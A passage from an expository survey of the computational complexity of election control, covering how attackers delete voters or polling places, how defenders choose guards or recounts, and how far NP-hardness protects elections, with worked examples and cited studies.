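Conversely, an attacker can sometimes change the winner by deleting one candidate but not by deleting one voter. Suppose five voters rank the candidates a > b > c, three rank them b > c > a, and three rank them c > b > a. If the attacker removes b, b's three votes pass to c, who beats a 6–5. If the attacker instead removes one voter, a still wins, with at least four votes to three.

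These examples establish the differences whether or not P = NP. One attack is easy under plurality and the other is NP-complete, but that would distinguish them only if P ≠ NP.

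## Choosing which voter groups to protect

Officials can make an attack on a plurality election harder without changing the voting rule, by guarding polling places or auditing voting machines, but they seldom have the resources to protect all of them. Yin and colleagues model the choice of what to protect as a game between a defender, who can guard up to ℓ groups of voters, and an attacker, who can target up to k groups. The attacker deletes each targeted group that the defender has not guarded.

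The defender moves first. Both sides know how many votes each candidate has in each group. The defender wants the original winner to win again, while the attacker wants either to stop that candidate (destructive control) or to make a chosen rival win (constructive control). In the destructive game, a tie counts as a success for the attacker.

The defender may choose at random which places to guard. The attacker then knows the probabilities but not which places were chosen. Yin and colleagues argue that the attacker can learn the probabilities during the long preparation an attack requires, by studying how officials placed guards in past elections or by running the same software as the defender.

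### An example with four polling places

| Polling place | a | b | Lead of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| East | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| South | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| West | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Total | 34 | 27 | 7 |

Suppose the attacker can delete two places and wants to stop a from winning. Deleting any two of North, East and South puts b ahead, but deleting only one of them leaves a ahead. Deleting West would only help a.

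Two guards make a's victory certain if they stand at two of the first three places, because the attacker can then delete only one of those three. A single guard at a fixed place is useless, since the attacker deletes the other two. But if the defender draws North, East or South with equal probability, there is a two in three chance that the guard is at one of the attacker's two targets. Candidate a then wins with probability 2/3. (This works only if the guard's position stays secret. An attacker who could see it before striking would always succeed.)

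No other lottery does better. Let x_N, x_E and x_S be the probabilities of guarding North, East and South, and let p be the defender's guaranteed probability of winning. An attack on North and East fails only if the guard is at one of them, so p ≤ x_N + x_E. Likewise, p ≤ x_N + x_S and p ≤ x_E + x_S. Adding the three inequalities gives 3p ≤ 2(x_N + x_E + x_S) ≤ 2, so p ≤ 2/3.

### Ruling out every attack

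With two candidates, a defender who wants to guarantee the result should protect the ℓ voter groups where the winner's lead is largest. The attacker's best response is to delete the k groups with the next largest leads, so subtracting those k leads from the winner's overall lead shows whether the protection is enough.

With more candidates, the voter groups that matter against one rival may not matter against another. A destructive attacker can test the rivals one at a time, in polynomial time, but the defender must choose a single set of groups to protect that works against all of them. Yin and colleagues proved that deciding whether protecting ℓ groups can prevent every destructive attack is NP-complete, so defence is harder to compute than attack in this case.

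The problem is in NP because a computer can check any proposed set of guards by running the attacker's fast method on the unguarded places. Yin and colleagues proved it NP-hard by a reduction from Hitting Set, the problem of choosing a few interpreters who together cover every language. Each interpreter becomes a polling place and each language becomes a rival. The winner leads a rival by one vote at each place where the interpreter speaks that rival's language, and ties with the rival everywhere else. If Ines and Jo speak the first language and Jo and Karl speak the second, the winner leads the first rival by one vote at Ines's and Jo's places and ties at Karl's, and leads the second rival by one vote at Jo's and Karl's places and ties at Ines's.

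| Polling place | a | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jo | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker may delete every unguarded place. A rival ties with candidate a if the attacker deletes all the places where a leads that rival, so the defender must guard at least one speaker of each language. Guarding Jo is enough, but if the defender guards only Ines, the attacker can delete the other two places and leave a and r₂ tied.

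The same construction shows that the defender's problem can be hard even when the attacker is weak. If every language has exactly two speakers, two deletions are enough for any successful attack, yet this case of Hitting Set, known as Vertex Cover, is still NP-complete. If the attacker can delete only one place, the problem is easy, because the defender only needs to guard every place whose loss alone would change the winner.

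For constructive attacks, the defender's problem is coNP-complete even without guards, because the defender is then safe exactly when no attack exists, and finding a constructive attack on groups is NP-complete. Yin and colleagues proved that the problem is also coNP-hard with guards, by a reduction from Set Cover that adds two polling places for each guard. One is a decoy with one vote for each rival, and the other has one vote for the attacker's favourite. Whenever the defender guards a place that the attacker planned to delete, one more decoy stays unguarded. The attacker can delete that decoy instead, which works at least as well because it takes a vote from every rival.

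### Few candidates, few guards and few attacks

Dey and colleagues show that the problem is hard with three candidates and large vote totals. The difficulty arises because the defender may have to balance one rival against the other. Suppose the defender can protect two voter groups and the attacker can delete any number of the others.

| Polling place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
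| Lead of a over b | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | −15 |
| Lead of a over c | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −5 |

The attacker deletes every unguarded place except the sixth. To stay ahead, candidate a needs the guarded places to give total leads of at least 16 over b and at least 6 over c. The two leads at each of the first five places add up to 11, so at two guarded places they add up to 22. Since 16 and 6 also add up to 22, the total lead over b must be exactly 16, which means guarding places 3 and 5. With longer lists of larger numbers, finding places whose leads add up to an exact target is NP-complete.

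Dey and colleagues also found that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of guards alone and in the number of attacks alone. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the two numbers together, by the following method:

1. Find a successful attack on at most k unguarded places. If there is none, the defence is complete.
2. If no guards remain, give up on this branch.
3. Otherwise any successful defence must guard at least one of the attacked places. Try each of them in turn, and return to step 1.

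In the example with North, East, South and West, an attack on North and East succeeds, so the defender must guard one of them. If the defender guards North, an attack on East and South still succeeds, so the defender must also guard East or South, after which no attack succeeds.

The method makes at most k choices for each guard, so it examines at most k^ℓ complete sets of guards. With three attacks and five guards, it examines at most 243 of the roughly eight trillion ways to place five guards among 1,000 polling places. The method depends on finding attacks quickly, so it does not work for constructive control, where the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of attacks even without guards.

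Dey and colleagues also tested two simple greedy methods on elections with five candidates and 12,000 voters, and report that both performed well.

### The fewest guards that guarantee safety

Li, Jiang and Wu (2017), in *Protecting Elections with Minimal Resource Consumption*, study how many guards a defender should budget for when an attacker can delete any number of unguarded voter groups to make the winner lose. The problem is NP-hard, but they give an approximation algorithm that deals with one rival candidate at a time.

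To help a rival, the attacker deletes every unguarded place where the winner leads that rival and leaves the places where the rival leads. The winner's guarded leads must therefore add up to more than the rival's leads elsewhere. In the four-place example, b leads by six votes in West. Guarding North protects a lead of only five, but guarding East as well raises it to nine, so guarding these two places is enough even if the attacker can delete all the others.

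The algorithm protects the voter groups in which the winner has the largest leads over the first rival, until that rival cannot catch up. It then takes each remaining rival in turn, keeping the groups already protected and adding more if necessary. For each rival, it adds at most as many groups as the smallest set that stops every rival contains, so with m candidates it protects at most m − 1 times the minimum number of groups.

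When there are many candidates, results on covering problems give a better guarantee. The defender must protect groups that provide enough guarded leads against every rival, which gives the same type of integer program as deleting voters under approval voting. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore get within a factor of order ln m of the optimum. The reduction from Hitting Set shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless P = NP.

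Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on random elections with up to 50 groups and 15 candidates. It needed slightly more guards than an exact method, but fewer than either of two simpler strategies. One guarded groups at random, and the other started with the groups where the winner had the most votes.

### Finding the best lottery

If the defender has too few guards to rule out every attack, the best lottery is the solution of a linear program. Let x_s be the probability of choosing a set of guards s, and let W(s, A) be 1 if the original winner survives attack A against those guards and 0 otherwise. The defender maximises p subject to

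Σ x_s · W(s, A) ≥ p for every attack A,

where the sum runs over all possible sets of guards. This program is easy to solve when it is small, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place ten guards among 100 polling places.

Yin and colleagues use the double-oracle method to avoid listing them all. Other researchers had developed this method for large games where one side's gain is the other's loss. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one side's best reply to the other side's lottery.

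1. Start with a few sets of guards and a few attacks.
2. Solve the small game that allows only these choices. This gives a lottery for each side.
3. Among *all* possible attacks, find the best one against the defender's lottery. Among all possible sets of guards, find the best one against the attacker's lottery.
4. If either side can improve its result, add the new choices and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

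In the four-place example, the method can start with a guard at North and an attack on North and East.

| Round | Guarded places allowed | Attacks allowed | Chance that a wins | Choice to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North + East | 100% | attack East + South |
| 2 | North | the above, East + South | 0% | guard East |
| 3 | North, East | the above | 100% | attack North + South |
| 4 | North, East | all three pairs | 50% | guard South |
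| 5 | North, East, South | all three pairs | 67% | none |

When the method stops, neither side has a better choice anywhere in the full game, so the defender's lottery is optimal. The method always stops, because each round adds at least one new choice and the number of choices is finite, but it can take a long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs artificial games, not elections, in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game's description if the method picks unluckily among equally good replies.

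Both searches in step 3 are computationally hard. The attacker's problem is easy if the guards' positions are fixed, but Yin and colleagues proved that finding an attack that works against every possible draw of a lottery is NP-complete, even with two candidates. Suppose candidate a leads by one vote overall and by one vote at every place except one that is always guarded. Deleting any unguarded place then produces a tie, so the attacker needs a list of targets that includes at least one unguarded place for each draw. This is again Hitting Set, with the unguarded places in each draw corresponding to the speakers of a language.

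Yin and colleagues therefore write each search as an integer program, with a yes/no variable for every polling place. The printed condition for a successful defence mistakenly requires the winner to keep a lead of at least one vote per polling place, when a lead of one vote in total is enough.

To save time, the computer first tries a quick search that may miss the best reply. For the attacker, this search takes several likely sets of guards whose combined probability exceeds the attacker's current chance of success. It then looks for an attack that avoids every place guarded in any of these sets and still stops the winner. Any such attack improves the attacker's chance of success. If the quick search fails, the computer solves the integer program instead, so the final lottery is still exactly optimal.

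### When a third candidate may win

The double-oracle method does not apply directly to constructive control, because the attacker's and defender's interests are no longer exactly opposed. Both fail if a third candidate wins.

Yin and colleagues instead solve two simpler games. In the first, the attacker only wants to stop the original winner, which gives a lower bound on the defender's chance of success against the real attacker, who wants a favourite to win. In the second, the defender only wants to stop that favourite, which gives an upper bound. The defender then uses whichever game's lottery performs better against the real attacker. This was optimal in all but one of 1,500 random elections.

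A shortcut often makes a lottery unnecessary. The defender looks for any candidate c whom the guards can keep ahead of the attacker's favourite. For each c, the defender guards the polling places where c's lead over the favourite is largest, then checks whether c stays ahead after the attacker deletes the k places with the next largest leads. With seven guards and 20 polling places, this almost always found a way to stop the favourite from winning, though the original winner could still lose.

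### The experiments

Yin and colleagues compared the optimal lottery with two simpler defences. One gives every set of guards the same probability, and the other always guards the places where the winner is furthest ahead of the strongest local rival. In the four-place example, the equal lottery sometimes wastes the guard on West, and a has a 50% chance of winning. The fixed defence always guards North, and a cannot win.

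The tests used random elections in which each candidate received between 0 and 100 votes at each polling place. Most tests changed one quantity at a time from a standard case of ten polling places, four candidates, two guards and two attacks, using 101 elections per setting. The optimal lottery beat both alternatives in every setting, usually by a wide margin. *Optimally Protecting Elections* reports the same result for 30 polling places and five candidates. All candidates had the same expected support in these elections, so close races were common.

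The experiments ran on a laptop with a 1.7 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory. As the number of places or guards grew, the double-oracle method became much faster than solving the full linear program. Adding the quick searches increased the number of rounds but made each one far shorter.

Yin and colleagues also used two sets of real votes. One came from the 12 largest districts of Michigan in the 2016 US presidential election, where only two candidates had enough support to matter. The other came from the 2002 French presidential election and had 2,597 ballots, 16 candidates and six districts. The optimal lottery again did best in both. In an extreme case in the French data, it reduced the attacker's chance of success from 100% to almost zero.

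The French ballots, however, come from an experiment rather than the official vote. PrefLib's *2002 French Presidental Election* lists them as approval ballots that researchers collected alongside the first round. In *Approval Voting*, Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003) report running the experiment in only two towns, Orsay and Gy-les-Nonains, where participants approved 3.15 candidates on average. Approval totals fit the model because the game uses only each candidate's total in each district, but the result does not show how well guards would have protected the presidential election.

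In a further test, the defender knew only how likely different vote totals were, while the attacker knew the true ones. The defender drew a sample of possible elections and chose the lottery with the best average result across them. When the true election was one of 60 possibilities, a sample of at most six was enough for a nearly optimal defence. But these elections differed only slightly from one another. In what Yin and colleagues call the high-uncertainty case, the typical error was about 4.5 votes on totals averaging 200, and a defender who relies on an opinion poll may be much further off.

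### When the attacker moves first

The defender's disadvantage comes partly from moving first. Dey and colleagues also studied the reverse order, in which the attacker commits to k targets and the defender then protects up to ℓ of them. In the four-place example, if the defender can protect one place, the attacker needs three targets in this order. If the attacker chooses only two, the defender protects one of them and candidate a still wins.

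In this order, the attacker's problem is harder than the defender's original problem. Dey and colleagues showed that it is W[1]-hard even when parameterized by the numbers of attacks and guards together, although the same parameters make the defender's problem tractable. The attacker's problem is also coNP-hard with three candidates and large vote totals.

With recounts, the defender moves after the attacker. Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots*, consider an attacker who falsifies the counts in some districts and a defender who can then recount a limited number of them. If the candidate with the most votes overall wins, choosing which districts to recount is NP-complete even with three candidates. If the candidate who carries the most districts wins, the problem is in P when all districts count equally and NP-complete when they have different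 weights.

With weighted districts, the attacker's problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether one side has a move that succeeds against every possible reply. *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery* (2020) shows that protecting voters from bribery, where the defender moves first, can also be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even in very restricted cases, although some versions are in P.

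Recounts can correct false totals only if the ballots survive. Elkind and colleagues point out that recounts are of little use after someone has burned down the polling station. A defender against deletion therefore usually has to act before the attack.

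## Judging what a hardness proof says about a rule's safety

A hardness proof suggests that an attacker cannot work out which voters to delete, whereas guards and recounts protect the votes themselves. Researchers disagree about how much safety a hardness proof gives a real election.

### Computing an attack and carrying it out

The time it takes to compute an attack can be long even when the number of voters it removes is small, and vice versa.

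Suppose a million people vote in a plurality election, 700,000 for a and 300,000 for p. For p to win alone, an attacker must delete 400,001 of a's voters. Computing this number takes only simple subtraction, but the attack requires removing 40% of the electorate.

Suppose 1,000 people vote in an approval election, where finding the smallest set of voters to delete is NP-hard in general. Candidate p and twenty rivals have 400 approvals each, and one voter approves all twenty rivals but not p. Deleting that voter makes p the sole winner. The attacker can find this voter with at most 1,000 recounts, leaving out a different voter each time.

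A computer can try every pair of voters if the attack needs only two deletions, but if it needs ten, there are far too many sets to try. NP-hardness therefore gives the least protection in the closest elections, where the attacker needs to delete the fewest voters.

NP-hardness is a property of a rule over an unlimited collection of elections, not of any single election, because for each single election some program simply prints the right answer. The number of voters who must be deleted to change the result depends on the ballots in a particular election, and no faster computer or better algorithm can lower it.

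### The argument for complexity as a shield

No sensible voting rule can be immune to voter deletion. Suppose a rule makes a candidate the sole winner whenever every voter ranks that candidate first. If two voters have different favourites, at least one of those favourites is not the sole winner, and deleting the other voter makes it so. The case for relying on complexity is therefore that an organiser who cannot make the attack impossible may still be able to make it too hard to find.

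Public-key cryptography already relies on computational hardness, since breaking its codes would take more time than any attacker has. Under approval voting, the organiser can still count the votes easily, but the attacker's problem has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. This protection needs no guards or secrecy. It also doesn't require honest officials, which matters when the attacker runs the election.

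Hemaspaandra and colleagues add that computer systems may hold votes with thousands or millions of voters and candidates, so methods that work only for small elections would not be enough. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), extensive research on control grew out of a belief that complexity is "a robust barrier against strategic behavior".

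The comparison with cryptography is imperfect, because cryptographers generate keys at random from a collection in which they believe nearly every key is hard to break, while an organiser has to accept whatever ballots the voters cast. NP-hardness guarantees only that, if P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on *some* elections, and those elections may never occur.

### How often the hard cases occur

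Rothe and Schend (2018), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, tested this by attacking random elections. They used 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 voters and the same choices for the number of candidates, and generated 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations. The rankings came from two models:

- **Impartial culture:** every ranking is equally likely, and voters choose independently.
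- **Two mainstreams:** the computer draws two rankings at random to represent the main currents of opinion. Each voter has a one in three chance of holding the first, a one in three chance of holding the second, and otherwise holds some other ranking.

The attacker could add or delete a number of voters or candidates equal to at most a third of the number of voters in the election. The program first checked for some cases in which no attack could succeed, and sorted the voters or candidates to try the most promising ones early. It then tried possible sets until it found a successful attack, had tried them all, or had run for ten minutes.

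The experiments on plurality covered fourteen attacks with no known fast method, in 504,000 elections altogether. They did not include deleting voters, because a fast method for that is known. In the selected results below, each range runs from the election size with the fewest successful attacks to the size with the most, and each time-out figure is a share of 18,000 elections.

| Attack on plurality | Success, impartial culture | Time-outs | Success, two mainstreams | Time-outs |
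|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add candidates to make p win | 0–20% | 50% | 0–3% | 34% |
| Add candidates to stop p | 70–99% | 7% | 47–60% | 25% |
| Delete candidates to make p win | 5–66% | 37% | 22–40% | 35% |
| Split voters, ties advance, to make p win | 0–54% | 24% | 0–13% | 23% |
| Split voters, ties advance, to stop p | 55–100% | 4% | 15–59% | 35% |

(The published figures for deleting candidates to stop p match those for another rule, fallback voting, in every entry. That may be a copying error, so the table omits them.)

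All of these problems are NP-hard, but the program often found an attack that stopped p from winning. It much less often found one that made p win. It timed out most often when trying to make p win by splitting the *candidates*, between 50% and 65% of the time.

Rothe and Schend also tested voter deletion under Bucklin voting, where it is NP-hard to make p win. A Bucklin count starts with each voter's first choice, then adds second choices, and so on, until some candidate has been counted on more than half the ballots. Depending on the size of the election, the program found successful deletions in 2% to 100% of elections under impartial culture and in 1% to 42% with two mainstreams. It ran out of time in 11% of cases under impartial culture and 7% with two mainstreams. Success was more likely with more voters and less likely with more candidates.

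When the program times out, an attack may or may not exist. With 64 voters, the attacker may delete 21, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose them, so the program could seldom prove that no attack existed. A longer time limit could only have raised the number of successes. But a success may involve deleting up to a third of the voters, so an attack that was easy to find could still be hard to carry out.

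Rothe and Schend suggest that the hard cases seldom appeared because the elections in NP-hardness proofs have an intricate structure that random voting is unlikely to produce. Among random logical formulas, the hardest cases cluster at a sharp boundary between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable ones. Rothe and Schend looked for such a boundary in their own results but found none.

Real votes may have a structure that makes an attack easier. Rothe and Schend cite a finding by Faliszewski and colleagues that control problems can lose their NP-hardness when voters' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be placed in an order, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction.

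Under approval voting, finding the fewest voters to delete so that a candidate p wins is NP-hard in general, but it takes only polynomial time if every voter approves an unbroken stretch of the left–right order. In that case, a voter who doesn't approve p supports only candidates on one side of p, so the attacker can handle each side separately. The attacker starts at the far left and finds the first rival who still has to lose approvals. Among the voters who approve that rival but not p, the attacker deletes those whose approvals reach furthest to the right, since this takes the most approvals from the rivals still to come. The attacker repeats this until reaching p, then does the same from the far right.

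### Solving hard cases with standard software

Checking sets one by one is a poor way to solve an NP-hard problem. In *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2018) instead wrote the deletion of voters or candidates as integer programs and gave them to CPLEX, a commercial solver. They looked for the largest set of voters who can stay while candidate p wins, which is equivalent to finding the smallest set to delete.

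For Condorcet voting, one can write such a program as follows. Let y_v be 1 if voter v stays and 0 if the attacker deletes v, and let a_rv be 1 if v prefers p to rival r and −1 otherwise. The attacker has to

maximise Σ y_v, subject to Σ a_rv · y_v ≥ 1 for each rival r,

where both sums run over the voters. The condition ensures that p wins each head-to-head vote.

A solver first allows fractional values of y_v. This version is easy to solve and gives an upper limit on how many voters can stay. The solver then fixes some voters as staying or leaving and recalculates the limit. If the new limit is no higher than the number who stay in an attack it has already found, it can drop every set that agrees with those choices, sometimes trillions of them.

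Polyakovskiy and colleagues tested the programs on elections from PrefLib. CPLEX found optimal solutions for all of them quickly on an ordinary personal computer, and the researchers report that even hard cases from larger elections took a reasonable time.

Such software can still take exponential time on some elections, but an attacker needs it to work only on the election they want to change. These results are therefore strong evidence that NP-hardness alone is not enough protection.

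### The defenders' replies

Rothe and Schend's success rates probably overstate what a badly informed attacker could do. Their program had access to every ballot, but most real attackers have only a poll or a rough idea of local opinion.

The defenders can also cite Hemaspaandra and colleagues' argument that hardness under full information carries over to more general models, so an attacker who knows less cannot expect a method that always works.

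This still concerns the worst case. A badly informed attacker may also settle for a good chance of winning instead of looking for the smallest deletion that guarantees a win. Extra deletions can then make up for missing information, at least if the attacker is able to make them.

Tests with at most 128 voters and 128 candidates are also weak evidence about far larger elections. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the election, so a method that takes seconds for a committee may be too slow for an automated system with a million candidates. But most elections for public office have few candidates, and when the number of candidates is fixed, deletion is in P under every scoring rule.

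A more modest defense is that a hardness proof is only meant as a first step. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* calls establishing a problem's theoretical complexity "a foundational step" towards understanding it. A proof that most elections are hard to attack, under a realistic model of how people vote, would be much better evidence that computational hardness protects elections. Leonid Levin developed a theory of average-case hardness for this kind of proof, but it is difficult to apply and its results depend on the chosen distribution of votes.

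An NP-hardness proof gives an organiser choosing a rule reason to expect that no single fast method works for attacking every election, but it does not guarantee that any particular election is safe. Hemaspaandra and colleagues advise organisers to choose a rule according to the kinds of control they most want to prevent. In an election with few candidates, the number of voters an attacker would have to remove is a more useful guide to safety than a hardness proof.

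### Knowing that an attack exists and finding it

Most hardness research studies the yes/no problem of whether an attacker can succeed by deleting at most k voters. But an attacker needs to know which voters to delete. If finding them could be hard even when the yes/no problem was easy, a rule classed as vulnerable might still be safe in practice.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, proved that this cannot happen with voter deletion, whatever the voting rule and whether the aim is constructive or destructive. A fast yes/no test always leads to a fast way of finding the voters. One method is this:

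1. Use the test to find the deletion cost k*.
2. Take any voter v and ask whether k* − 1 further deletions would be enough if v were gone.
3. If the answer is yes, delete v for good and reduce k* by one. If it is no, keep v.
4. Move on to the next voter, and stop when k* reaches zero.

The answer is yes exactly when v belongs to a smallest successful set. Later deletions cannot change a no, so the attacker never has to reconsider a rejected voter. With 1,000 voters, the attacker needs about ten tests to find k* and at most 1,000 more to choose which voters to delete.

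In the earlier approval election, the smallest attack deletes A and B, but a greedy attacker starts with C. An attacker using this method first checks whether one more deletion would be enough after deleting C. It would not, so the attacker leaves C in. The same check succeeds for A, and the next one succeeds for B, so the attacker deletes both and has found the smallest set.

The same paper shows that other attacks can behave differently. If P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, some voting rules make it easy to tell whether bribery, manipulation or splitting the voters can succeed, but impossible to find the successful action in polynomial time. (NP ∩ coNP contains the yes/no problems in which both answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. The condition is true if factoring large whole numbers is hard, as cryptographers widely believe.)

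The proof for manipulation uses an artificial rule. The candidates' names encode a logical formula, and the order of candidates on each ballot sets every variable to true or false. A ballot makes its first choice a winner only if these values make the formula true. The rule elects someone only when the formula belongs to a special collection. A computer can easily confirm that any formula in this collection can be made true, but no fast method always finds the values that do so. An attacker who controls one ballot therefore knows that some vote would make p win, but may be unable to find it.

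Such a trick does not work with deletion, because removing a voter produces a smaller election of the same kind, and the attacker has only n voters to test. A changed ballot, by contrast, could contain any ranking of the candidates. With twenty candidates there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, far too many to test individually.

When two attacks succeed in exactly the same elections, a later question is whether a solution to one yields a solution to the other. The identical attacks that split the candidates to stop p show why this needs an argument. Once the chair has found a group of candidates that eliminates p, that group can be either side of the split if both sides hold preliminary elections. If only one side does, the group must be that side. Chavrimootoo and colleagues cite *Search versus search for collapsing electoral control types*, in which Carleton and colleagues compare such pairs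 as search problems. Deleting voters under plurality has no identical counterpart, so the question does not arise there.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 solves 3-SAT with n variables in time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but faster than n^0.99 or any other fixed power below n.

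NP-hardness proofs do not use the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open, so every NP-hardness result in the study of control stands.

Another reason to believe that P ≠ NP is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Bill Gasarch found this more persuasive than the many failed attempts to find such an algorithm, and he knew of no comparable theorem in favour of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He made this comparison in a draft written about two years before he published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

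The new algorithm also doesn't help an attacker whose difficulty comes from large weights and prices. The hardness proof for voters with weights and prices starts from Partition, a special case of Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum. The best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers.

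The results that lose their support are lower bounds on running time. Approval voting gives an example, derived here from Vertex Cover, which asks for the smallest set of people in a network that includes at least one end of every link. Let each link be a rival and each person a voter who approves the links they belong to, and let two extra voters approve only p. Every candidate then has two approvals. For p to win alone, each link must lose at least one of its voters, so the smallest deletion is exactly the smallest vertex cover. (Deleting an extra voter doesn't help, because every rival would then have to lose both approvals.)

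A network of n people thus becomes an election with n + 2 voters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm for Vertex Cover, and therefore none for deletion under approval voting, has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, so these elections are no longer evidence that deletion takes exponential time. Deletion may still take exponential time in other approval elections, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow points out.

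In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, to recover many such bounds in a slightly weaker form. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm running in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0, can decide whether a logical formula of length L has a solution. The formula is a list of clauses, as in 3-SAT, but the clauses can have any length.

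The new algorithm doesn't contradict this hypothesis, because its exponent is not smaller than L by a fixed power. For Vertex Cover, and so for the approval elections above, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99), whereas the older hypothesis ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than n. A reduction that enlarges its input gives a weaker bound. For example, if it turns a formula of size s into an election of size s², the hypothesis rules out only exponents smaller than the square root of the election's size by a fixed power.

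Gasarch suggests an even weaker replacement, that for *some* c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). Either hypothesis could also be false, and he jokes about AI disproving the revised conjectures for other problems.

W-hardness results still rest on the conjecture that clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm, written FPT ≠ W[1], but without the hypothesis to support it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, treats FPT ≠ W[1] as a separate assumption. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is not known to imply it, but a stronger conjecture proposed by Szeider does. Under Szeider's conjecture, no algorithm solves a clique problem on a k-by-k grid, where one point must be chosen from each row, in time 2^o(k log k), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than k · log k.

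Molter shows that several older running-time bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] alone, in a weaker form. The older bounds ruled out any algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of a given function. The weaker bounds rule out such an algorithm only if one can compute, for each fraction, how large the input must be before the exponent falls below it.

For clique itself, the loss is larger. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the time to find k mutual friends among n people is n raised to an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. FPT ≠ W[1] implies only that the exponent cannot stay fixed, which would allow an exponent of √k. Finding 25 friends among 1,000 people would then take 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 10⁷⁵ for an exponent of k. Similarly, there is probably no algorithm with a fixed exponent for choosing k polling places to close so that p wins, but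 the W[2]-hardness proof does not rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows slowly with k.
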